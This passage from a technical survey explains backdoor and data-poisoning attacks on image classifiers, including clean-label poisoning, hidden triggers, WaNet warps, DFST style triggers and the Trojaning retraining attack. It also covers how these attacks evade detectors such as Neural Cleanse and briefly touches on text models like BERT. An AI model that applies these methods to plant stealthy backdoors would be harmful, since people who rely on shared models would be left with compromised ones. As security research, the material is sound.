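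In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample has a label that looks correct to a person. The simplest version puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so a truck with a white square is labelled "truck". This works poorly because the network can learn to classify these images without the trigger. In the worked example from BadNets, a stamped picture of a cat labelled "truck" pushed the trigger's weight $w$ upwards with a gradient of 0.999. If the network already gives a picture of a truck a 99.1% probability of being a truck, adding the trigger produces a gradient of only 0.009. The stamped and unstamped versions also have the same label, so ignoring the trigger barely increases the training loss. The gradient is larger early in training, but it shrinks as the network learns to recognise trucks.

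Turner and colleagues tested this simple attack on CIFAR-10. Even with the trigger on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker would have to poison about 70% of the target class for the attack to work.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had more success on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a faint brightness ramp that lightened the image from left to right. When they added the ramp to 20% of the target class's training images, success rates ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the target digit. At 40%, the rates ranged from 69% to 91%, and below 20% they fell quickly. The digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so a network can easily detect even a faint ramp. The ramp was hard to detect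 on photographs of traffic signs, so they used a wave pattern there instead.

Barni and colleagues point out that the trigger should be sufficient for the target label but not necessary, so an attacker can't just poison the whole class. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 images of a class in their own attack, the network relied on it completely and misclassified clean images of that class.

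### Making the picture harder to learn

Turner and colleagues solved this by keeping the correct label but altering the picture so that its contents are harder to classify. Suppose the alteration reduces the probability that the classifier assigns to "truck" without the trigger from 99.1% to 10%. The gradient on $w$ is then 0.9, almost as large as with a wrong label. The alteration has to be small enough that a person still sees a truck.

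One way to do this uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images. For a picture $x_1$ from the target class and a picture $x_2$ from another class, the attacker searches for the lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the two pictures most closely. The attacker then moves part of the way from one to the other:

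$$x = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

At $\tau=0$ the result is approximately the original picture, and at $\tau=1$ it is approximately the other one. (The paper's formula reverses $\tau$, but its pictures follow this direction.) Turner and colleagues used $\tau=0.2$, which makes a picture of a frog, for example, slightly blurred and slightly more like a horse. They then added the trigger and kept the label "frog".

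The other method uses adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier with weights $\theta$ and looks for the small change that increases its loss the most:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the total change, measured by the norm $p$. In the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 300 in the Euclidean norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would move each value by about 5 out of 255.

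The adversarial version had a success rate above 50% for half of the classes with 75 poisoned images, which is 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set. All the poisoned images the researchers inspected looked consistent with their labels. The attack didn't noticeably affect clean accuracy unless they poisoned the whole target class.

These first results used a fully visible trigger in one corner and no data augmentation. With random flips and crops, the corner trigger stopped working. Turner and colleagues then put it in all four corners, and augmentation made this version more effective. They also made the trigger fainter by changing each of its pixels by only 16 levels. This version needed about 300 poisoned images. As in the face recognition experiments, a stronger trigger at test time helped a great deal. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the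 fully visible one succeeded almost every time.

Turner and colleagues also checked whether the network was ignoring the altered contents of the poisoned images. During training, its loss on these images was no higher than on clean ones. When they removed the trigger from them, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger.

Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it, so making an image harder to classify isn't enough on its own. A very noisy image has no strong features for the trigger to override, so the network can learn a weak association that fails on a clear picture of a cat. An adversarial change adds features of a wrong class, and the network has to learn a trigger strong enough to override them. Turner and colleagues think this may also explain why adversarial changes worked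 better than the GAN, whose images were blurry.

### Poison that doesn't contain the trigger

The poisoned images in the label-consistent attack still contain the trigger, so an inspector could notice the same pattern in several of them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training set. The victim builds a classifier on a pre-trained encoder, and the attacker wants it to classify images from a source class as the target class when they have a small coloured patch.

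Let $s'$ be a source image with the patch, $b$ an ordinary image from the target class, and $f$ the encoder. The attacker looks for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

$$\arg\min_z \|f(z)-f(s')\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-b\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon = 16$ levels of the target image, so $z$ looks like the target class and its label is correct. But the feature vector of $z$ is close to that of a patched source image. Since the downstream classifier takes only feature vectors as input, training on $z$ has nearly the same effect as training on the patched source image with a false label, which is the method BadNets uses.

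Saha and colleagues optimised many poisoned images together so that the backdoor would work on new images. At each step they drew new source images, put the patch on them in random places, and matched each poisoned image with the nearest patched image in feature space. They then moved the poisoned images a little closer to their matches and undid any change beyond the pixel limit.

They tested the attack on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. The poisoned classifier correctly classified 43.7% of patched source images, compared with 98.7% for a clean classifier. Because there were only two classes, the attack's success rate was 56.3%. In the same setting, BadNets with visible patches and wrong labels reduced accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger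 made the attack only slightly less effective.

The attack is much weaker when the trigger has to work on images from many classes. In a classifier with 20 classes, the success rate fell from 69.3% with a single source class to 30.7% when any class could be the source. The attack also depends on the encoder staying the same. In a test with features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the user trained only the final layer and 64.6% when the user retrained three layers from scratch.

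This attack exploits a pre-trained encoder but doesn't poison it. The poison enters through the labelled data for the downstream classifier. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) reports that this kind of feature matching doesn't work on networks trained from scratch, and presents a hidden-trigger attack that does. According to Zeng and colleagues, the Sleeper Agent attack matches gradients instead of features, so training on the poisoned images changes the weights in much the same way as training on mislabelled images with a trigger.

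### What the attacker has to know

Attacks that use correctly labelled poison often require stronger assumptions about the attacker, such as access to examples of other classes. Someone who contributes face pictures, for instance, may have plenty of photographs of themselves but none of the other people in the training set. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed Narcissus for an attacker who has only examples of the target class and some public images related to the task. In earlier attacks, the trigger was arbitrary and the network had to learn to associate it with the class. Narcissus uses a substitute network to find a faint pattern that already pushes predictions towards the target class, which makes the association easier to learn.

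| Attack | What the attacker knows about the model | What data the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Their own images only |
| Barni and colleagues | Nothing | Part of the target class |
| Turner and colleagues | The design and training procedure | Images from all classes |
| Saha and colleagues | The encoder | Source and target images |
| *Sleeper Agent* | The model, or similar substitutes | Images from all classes |
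| Zeng and colleagues | The general task | Target images and related public images |

Some of these requirements can be relaxed. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who computed the adversarial changes using a network with a different architecture and training set. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than adding the trigger to unaltered images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus had a success rate of 85.81% with 0.05% of the training set poisoned, while earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72%. Success also depends on which images the attacker poisons. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), Narcissus had a success rate of 56.16% with randomly chosen images, 89.65% with hard-to-classify images, and 13.06% with easy ones. This supports Turner and colleagues' explanation and means an attacker can sometimes find hard images instead of making them.

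### Low poisoning rates in recent work

Some recent results make it hard to accept as a general rule that clean-label attacks are weaker than dirty-label ones. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that process images and text, still describes them as generally weaker, but *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports success rates above 99% with both clean and dirty labels on all the convolutional networks it tested. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' *Checkerboard* (2026), poisoning 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave a success rate of 95.72%, compared with 5.20% for the same trigger on a clean network.

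Yang and colleagues designed their trigger without training a network or looking at any images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a pattern in which neighbours differ as much as possible should stand out. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, they maximise

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each squared difference can be at most 4, which requires one neighbour to be $1$ and the other $-1$. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair and also maximises the second sum. On CIFAR-10, the attack makes alternate pixels 10 levels lighter or darker. Even one poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%.

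Yang and colleagues also ran older attacks with 20 images and the same limit on pixel changes. The success rates were 0.57% for the label-consistent attack, 0.36% for Barni and colleagues' wave pattern and 0.53% for Narcissus. These figures show how well the checkerboard works under tight limits, but they aren't a fair measure of the older attacks in general. Turner and colleagues had already found that their faintest trigger, which changed pixels by 16 levels, failed with 75 images. Results for Narcissus vary enormously between papers with different settings.

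The poisoning rate can also be misleading. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the training set, which was 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class (40%), and the attack succeeded 83.76% of the time. With 460 poisoned images, the success rate was 59.23%. An attacker who can contribute only a few pictures to a large collection would find this much harder than the CIFAR-10 attack, even though both poisoning rates are below 1%.

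### Transfer between architectures

Most of these attacks were developed on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. With the same 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the checkerboard attack had success rates of 89% to 99% on four convolutional networks, but 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers. With 100 poisoned images, the transformers' rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%.

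This doesn't necessarily mean that transformers resist the attack. Both transformers had lower clean accuracy than the convolutional networks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small to train them well from scratch. When they fine-tuned pre-trained networks on the ImageNet subset, the attack succeeded 79.21% of the time on a transformer, close to the 82.13% and 84.51% on two convolutional networks. That test used a different data set and poisoned a much larger share of the target class, so it only partly settles the question.

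The checkerboard doesn't depend on any network, but a trigger optimised on one network may not work as well on another. *IU* (2026) used a convolutional network to generate an almost invisible trigger, which transferred well to other convolutional networks and less well to a vision transformer. The success rate on the transformer was still 75.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports a success rate of over 99% on transformers, but its attacker had full access to the model, so this figure doesn't measure transfer from an unrelated network.

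*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses writing style as the trigger in clean-label attacks on text. With 5% of the training data poisoned, success rates were in a similar range on BERT and XLNet. Both are transformer language models, so this is an easier test than moving from a convolutional network to a transformer.

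## WaNet and triggers that change with each image

A patch trigger looks the same on every image, which makes it easier for an inspector to notice. A program can also reconstruct the trigger without seeing any poisoned images, by searching for a small patch that sends all of a set of clean images to the target class. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, runs this search for every class and flags any class that needs a much smaller patch than the others.

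Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, called the universal trigger an "Achilles heel". Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argued that most defences of the time relied on the trigger being the same for every image. They ran Neural Cleanse on networks with patch and blended triggers, and it recovered patterns similar to the white square they had used. Another defence, STRIP, overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the prediction changes. A fixed trigger often still works under the overlay, so an unusually stable prediction can reveal the attack. Both groups concluded that the trigger should differ from image to image.

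### Warping the picture

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the whole image slightly instead of adding anything to it. They reasoned that people easily notice something that doesn't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. They chose an uneven, elastic warp over a simple rotation or change of perspective because ordinary photographs already vary in those ways and could set off the backdoor by accident.

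The attacker creates the warp once and uses it for every image. It consists of a field $M$ that gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical shift:

$$M = \phi\Big(\uparrow\big(\psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s\big)\Big)$$

The attacker lays a grid of $k \times k$ control points over the image and gives each point two random numbers between $-1$ and $1$. The function $\psi$ divides these numbers by their mean absolute value, so that their average size is 1. The strength $s$ then scales them. The arrow stands for bicubic interpolation, which fills in the shifts between the control points so that neighbouring pixels move almost together. The function $\phi$ limits any shift past the edge of the image. Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, which gives 16 control points with an average shift of half a pixel along each axis.

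Suppose the field gives the pixel in column 10, row 20 a shift of 0.5 pixels to the right and 0.2 pixels down. The warped image takes its colour for that pixel from the point $(10.5, 20.2)$ in the original. This point lies between four pixels, so the program averages them, with a weight of 0.4 for each of the two in row 20 and 0.1 for each of the two in row 21. If there is a vertical edge here, with a brightness of 200 in column 10 and 100 in column 11, the pixel changes from 200 to 150. In a plain patch of sky where all four pixels have a value of 200, it doesn't change. The same warp therefore changes pixels by different amounts in different images.

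Nguyen and Tran found the warping almost invisible for $k$ below 6 and $s$ below 0.75. If either value is too small, the warped images are so close to the originals that the network treats their false labels as random mistakes, and the attack succeeds less often.

### Three kinds of training image

A network trained on clean images and warped, mislabelled ones had high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and reconstructed its trigger as a few scattered points. Warping resamples the image and leaves small traces in individual pixels, and the network had learned to respond to these traces instead of the warp.

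To prevent this, WaNet's training program picks one of three treatments at random for each image $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases}(x,\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M),\; c) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M+R),\; y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ applies a warp, $c$ is the target class, and $R$ is a fresh set of random shifts, one pair for each pixel. Nguyen and Tran call the last treatment the noise mode. Its images also contain traces of resampling but keep their correct labels. A network that assigns every resampled image to the target class would get these images wrong, and they outnumber the attacked images two to one. To keep the loss low, the network has to distinguish $M$ from a distorted version of $M$. With the noise mode, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern about as large as the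 one for a clean network and no longer flagged the attacked network.

The random shifts in $R$ vary from one pixel to the next, so these examples teach the network to ignore rough versions of the chosen warp, but they don't directly teach it to ignore other smooth warps.

### Accuracy and human inspection

| Data set | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on randomly warped images |
|---|---|---|---|
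| MNIST (digits) | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA (faces, eight classes) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The choice of random field hardly affects the attack's success rate. Across eight CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different field, the rate averaged 99.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

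Later measurements suggest that WaNet can reduce clean accuracy more than these figures imply. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks under the same conditions. WaNet lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The loss was just as large with 0.3% of the data poisoned instead of 5%, so the number of mislabelled images doesn't explain it.

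For the human inspection test, Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic sign images and made a triggered copy of each. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. They repeated the test with four older kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Triggered images taken for genuine | Clean images taken for triggered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
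| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wave pattern | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was by far the hardest to spot, but the participants still caught 61.4% of the warped images, where guessing would have produced 50% wrong answers. The clues included a circle that wasn't quite round and an edge that was slightly curved. A warp is probably harder to hide in traffic signs, because people know what shape they should be. The participants also knew what to look for, which an ordinary inspector wouldn't.

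Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded on 96% of the warped ones, so the trigger still worked after being photographed. But the attacker had to warp the images digitally first. An attacker can't apply a half-pixel warp to a real street scene the way they could put a sticker on a stop sign.

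### A trigger that fails on other images

In their earlier input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran used a second network, the generator $g$, to produce a separate trigger for each image. They made two additions to the training so that each trigger would work only on its own image.

The first prevents the generator from producing the same trigger every time. For two images $x$ and $x'$, it adds a diversity loss:

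$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 apart and their triggers are 2 apart, the loss is 5. If the triggers are 20 apart, the loss is 0.5. As the triggers get closer to identical, the loss grows without limit.

The second is a cross-trigger mode, which works much like WaNet's noise mode. For 10% of images, the training program puts the trigger for $x'$ on $x$ and keeps the correct label of $x$. Another 10% of images get their own trigger and the target label.

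On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.32%. The network classified 94.65% of images correctly without a trigger and 88.16% with a trigger made for a different image. The attack needed both the cross-trigger mode and the diversity loss. Without the cross-trigger mode, accuracy on mismatched triggers was only about 10%, so a trigger made for one image worked on nearly all the others, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly score of 9.43, above its detection threshold of 2. Without the diversity loss, the generator made the same trigger for every image. Training then required two different labels for the same input, and the network's accuracy stayed at 10%.

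These triggers are designed to evade detection by algorithms, not by people. Nguyen and Tran called them unnatural and hoped to make them less noticeable, which WaNet did a few months later.

### A hidden string

Li and colleagues designed their sample-specific attack for an attacker who can only contribute training images. It uses steganography, which hides a message inside something else. One network learns to hide a short string in a picture with as little visible change as possible, while another learns to read it back. The attacker hides the same string, such as the name of the target class, in every poisoned image, but the faint noise that carries it depends on the picture. The victim trains a classifier on these images in the usual way, and the classifier learns to associate the hidden string with the target class.

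The attack is still dirty-label poisoning. With 10% of the training set poisoned, its success rate was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 100% on a set of 100 people's faces. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95% on both. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The attack doesn't reliably produce triggers that work on only one image. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to a different image, it still worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on faces. They suggest the rate is higher on faces because faces have similar features. The training set also contains no examples that pair a mismatched trigger with a correct label, so the network isn't trained to reject mismatched triggers.

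In one of Li and colleagues' tests on faces, with a network design called VGG-16, Neural Cleanse gave the sample-specific backdoor a higher anomaly score than the patch or blended one. This weakens the claim that the attack escapes detectors by avoiding a universal trigger. Li and colleagues still counted the result as resistance, because the reconstructed trigger looked meaningless. A meaningless trigger would make the backdoor harder to remove, but a user who only wants to know whether to trust a model could go by the score.

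### A change of style

DFST, short for deep feature space trojan, uses the look of a whole picture as the trigger. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another, on 250 photographs of sunsets and a sample of the classifier's training images. The trained generator makes any picture look as if it were taken at sunset. The attacker keeps the generator secret and uses it both to poison the training data and to trigger the backdoor later.

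As with WaNet, the network first learned something simpler than the attacker intended. It responded to the purplish tint of the sunset pictures, so a plain colour filter would also trigger the backdoor, and an existing scanner could detect it. Cheng and colleagues corrected this by repeating the following steps, which they call detoxification:

1. Compare the network's neurons on ordinary and sunset versions of the same pictures, and find those that react much more strongly to the sunset versions.
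2. Train another small network to alter ordinary pictures so that they activate these neurons and get the target label. Its output shows the simple feature that the classifier has learned.
3. Add the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels, and train the classifier again.

They stop when the second step no longer finds a simple feature. After each round, fewer neurons reacted strongly to the trigger, particularly in the early layers, which tend to detect simple features.

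Cheng and colleagues tested nine classifiers. After the initial poisoning, attack success rates were between 85.2% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Each test used only 200 images. Three scanners available at the time failed to detect the finished backdoors.

A sunset is normal in a photograph, so an image altered by DFST may not arouse suspicion on its own, but the change is obvious next to the original. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, the mean squared change to the pixels was about 56 times as large for DFST as for WaNet, and about 15 times as large for DFST as for a BadNets patch.

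### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | What stays the same | What changes with the image | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | The warp | The resulting pixel changes | The whole training process |
| Input-aware | The generator | The trigger pattern | The whole training process |
| Sample-specific | The hidden string | The noise that carries it | Some labelled training images |
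| DFST | The style and its generator | Colours and textures | The model, the data and the training process |

An attacker who controls training can check what the network has learned and correct it. DFST requires this control because the attacker has to inspect the network after every round. The input-aware attack trains its generator and classifier together, so that each adapts to the other. It is less clear that WaNet requires this control, since all three kinds of training image are labelled pictures, which a data contributor could also supply. With Nguyen and Tran's settings, though, the contributor would have to alter 30% of the training set.

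The sample-specific attack requires the least access, and its triggers are the least exclusive to the images they were made for. This fits the idea that stealthier attacks need more access, but the pattern is loose. In the same experiments, a blended trigger changed pixels by at most 23 levels, and the hidden string changed them by up to 83. But Li and colleagues found the blended pattern easier to see on dark backgrounds.

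### Compression, blurring and other networks

Websites and cameras usually compress pictures by discarding fine detail, which is where many invisible triggers are hidden. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both the training and the test images. WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 77.58% with one network design (ResNet18) and 16.74% with another (MobileNetV2). On faces, the rates were 79.00% and 77.43%. WaNet generally withstood compression better than two other invisible triggers, which had success rates of 12.53% and 44.17% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. This is probably because a warp moves whole shapes as well as fine detail.

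The compressed WaNet network also had a clean accuracy of 84.72%, compared with 93.57% for a clean network, which would itself be a warning sign. But these tests assume that the attacker supplies images and can't control how the victim stores them. Nguyen and Tran's attacker trains the network and can use uncompressed images, so compression could interfere only at test time.

Nguyen and Tran reported earlier results for the input-aware attack. Strong smoothing reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.65% to 35.24%, but the attack still succeeded 99.67% of the time. In another version, the target label depended on the true class, so putting most blurred pictures in one class would not produce a high success rate. Under the same smoothing, this version succeeded 35.29% of the time, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 34.76%. This suggests that the trigger still worked on nearly every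 picture the network could recognise.

The evidence on hidden strings is indirect because it comes from image-editing models, and classifiers might behave differently. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) tested StegaStamp, the steganography design that the sample-specific attack follows, as a trigger for these models. The trigger still worked after JPEG compression or after part of the picture was erased, but it worked poorly after rotation, cropping or blurring.

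The network's architecture can matter as much as image processing. Tajalli and colleagues measured WaNet success rates of 98.5% and 99.4% on two convolutional networks but only 22.12% on a small vision transformer. Poor training may again be part of the reason, since the transformer's clean accuracy was only about 80%. However, BadNets still had a 100% success rate on it.

### Current detectors

Defences still commonly assume that a trigger is small and consistent, an assumption these attacks were built to break. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, states that methods for reconstructing triggers worked in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It also warns that these methods depend on that assumption, which may not hold for complex attacks.

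But *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports that networks trained on image-dependent triggers also learn some that work on any image, as an unintended by-product. Its detector searches for these triggers and can detect WaNet networks without reconstructing the warp. So the noise mode makes the network's response more specific, but doesn't restrict it to a single warp.

WaNet also leaves traces inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues measured how strongly each trigger changes the activity of a network's last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, WaNet scored 10.7 and BadNets 3.90, although WaNet's pixel changes were smaller by most measures. On a different score, which also accounts for how a clean network reacts to the trigger and how much each part of the layer affects the output, WaNet scored 9.30 and BadNets 16.2. Images with DFST's trigger formed about as distinct a group in the network's features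 as images with BadNets' trigger. No attack family they tested had small traces in the pixels, the features and the weights at once.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that defences based on the model's weights could easily weaken the stealthy attacks, including those that assume the attacker controls the supply chain. Even that control did not keep the backdoor hidden from someone who could examine the model.

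## The Trojaning attack: retraining a finished classifier

The attackers described so far contribute training images or run the training themselves. But many classifiers are released as finished weight files, and their owners often keep the training data private. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2018 NDSS security conference, Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a backdoor using only such a file.

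The attacker downloads a classifier, alters it and republishes the altered copy. They can read and change all the weights but have none of the training or test data. In one scenario, a company publishes a network for self-driving cars, and the altered copy makes the car do a U-turn whenever a particular sign stands by the road. BadNets needed real training images to stamp with the trigger, but this attacker has none and has to work out both the trigger and a substitute training set from the weights.

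The main example is VGG-Face, a public network with 38 layers that recognises 2,622 people. The altered copy identifies any face with a small semi-transparent stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley.

### Choosing a neuron and making the trigger

The attacker first decides on the trigger's shape and position, for instance an Apple logo in one part of the picture. As in the earlier formula for patches, a mask $M$ marks the pixels inside this shape. The attacker then picks a neuron in one of the network's inner layers by the following rule:

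$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to neuron $t$. If one neuron has incoming weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, their absolute values total 1.6, so it ranks above a neuron with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, whose absolute values total 0.4. Liu and colleagues had found that some neurons hardly respond to the pixels in the mask, however long the search runs, and that these neurons tend to have weak connections. The rule uses only the weights from the preceding layer, which could be misleading in a deep network, but they found it good enough in practice.

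Next, the attacker looks for pixel values that excite the chosen neuron as much as possible. For neurons $n_1, n_2, \dots$ with target values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the cost of an input $x$ is

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_i \big(v_i - f_{n_i}(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_{n_i}(x)$ is the neuron's current value. Usually there is just one neuron. The search starts with random pixels inside the mask and zeros outside it, and repeats the step

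$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(\nabla_x \text{cost} \odot M\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. This is ordinary gradient descent with the roles reversed, since the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Multiplying by $M$ keeps everything outside the shape at zero.

In the paper's illustration, the chosen neuron has a value of 0.1 when the logo is plain, and the attacker sets a target of 100. The search ends with a multicoloured logo that raises the value to 10. This is still far from the target, and the squared error has only fallen from about 9,980 to 8,100. But the neuron is a hundred times as active as before, which is enough for the attack.

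On the face network, Liu and colleagues compared a neuron chosen by the selection rule with one chosen at random. The selected neuron's value rose from 0 to 107.06, while the random neuron's stayed at 0. After the remaining stages, the attack using the selected neuron worked on 91.6% of triggered images, with clean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% and 57.3% for the random neuron. This compares only one neuron of each kind, but the difference is large.

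### Reconstructing the training data

Retraining the network only on triggered images would damage its ability to recognise people, so the attacker also needs an example of every class. Liu and colleagues generate these examples with a similar search over the whole image. For person B, the search starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public collection. The network assigns this average face a low probability of being B, such as 0.1. The search then changes the pixels to reduce $(1 - F_B(x))^2$, where $F_B(x)$ is the probability of B, until this probability is close to 1. The result usually looks nothing like B, but it can replace B's photographs during retraining.

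Images made this way have many sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and the network might learn to rely on them. After each step, the program therefore replaces the image $x$ with a smoother image $y$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n-y_n)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(y_{i+1,j}-y_{i,j})^2+(y_{i,j+1}-y_{i,j})^2}$$

The first term keeps $y$ close to $x$, the second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

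Liu and colleagues tested the attack on the data set that came with each model, which they call the original data and which the attacker wouldn't have. They also used external data, which for faces meant photographs of people the network had never been trained to recognise. With denoising, the altered face network correctly classified 71.4% of clean original images, and the attack worked on 98.5% of triggered original images and 100% of triggered external ones. Without denoising, the figures were 69.7%, 98.9% and 100%. Denoising therefore raised clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and lowered the attack's success rate on original images by only 0.4 points. The unaltered network's clean accuracy was 78.0%, so even with denoising the attack reduced it by 6.6 points in this set-up.

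### Retraining the later layers

The attacker now has one reconstructed image for each person and uses it twice, once unchanged with that person's label and once with the trigger added and the label of the target, Buckley. Retraining starts from the existing weights and changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. This saves time and leaves intact the part of the network that responds to the trigger.

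In the illustration, retraining raises the weight from the chosen neuron to Buckley's output from 0.5 to 1. On a triggered image, where the neuron's value is 10, its contribution to Buckley's score rises from 5 to 10. As in the worked example for BadNets, adding 5 to the score multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. On an ordinary image, where the neuron's value is 0.1, the contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.1, which increases the odds by only 5%. Retraining also lowers other weights that lead to Buckley's output, which offsets this small bias towards him.

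### Why the trigger comes from the model

The same arithmetic shows why an arbitrary logo works poorly. Suppose the logo raised the neuron's value only from 0.1 to 0.2. To add 5 to Buckley's score on triggered images, the weight would have to increase by 25. That would also add 2.5 to his score on every ordinary image, multiplying his odds by about 12, and the network would start to misidentify other people as Buckley. According to Liu and colleagues, an arbitrary logo tends to have a small and fairly even effect on many neurons, so the attacker has no single strong connection to exploit.

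The researchers used some of the real training data to look for neurons that reacted to a given logo, then increased the weights from those neurons to the target. The resulting face network was 65% accurate on clean images, and the attack worked on 64% of triggered images.

They also tried optimising the trigger for the target's output instead of an inner neuron. On an otherwise blank image, this trigger gave the target a probability of 0.987. On real faces, it worked for only 18.7% of original images and 39.7% of external ones, while a trigger for an inner neuron worked for 100% of both. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in each case. No layers come after the output, so there was nothing to retrain, and the attacker had in effect made a universal adversarial patch.

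An attacker who uses this method gives up some of the freedom that makes backdoors attractive. They can choose the trigger's shape, position and transparency, but the search determines its colours, so an ordinary pair of glasses wouldn't work as a trigger.

In another failed attempt, Liu and colleagues used public photographs with the trigger instead of reconstructed data. They retrained the network with incremental learning, which trains an existing network on new examples while preserving what it learned before. The network then put 99% of the triggered public images in the target class, but only 36% of the triggered original images. Clean accuracy fell to 73.5%. Incremental learning changes the weights only slightly, which was not enough to override what the network had learned about the people in its training set. The trigger worked much better on photographs of strangers, presumably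 because the network had no high-confidence prediction to override. In the paper's demonstration, the unaltered network's top predictions for two strangers had probabilities of just 0.33 and 0.05.

The last alternative assumed that the attacker had a small part of the training data. Liu and colleagues retrained the network on larger and larger subsets, tracked how the weights changed, and extrapolated to the full data set. Linear extrapolation gave 39% clean accuracy and an 80% attack success rate, exponential extrapolation gave 64% and 68%, and quadratic extrapolation gave 1% on both.

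### Five applications

Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. The table has the four that are classifiers.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success on original data | Success on external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
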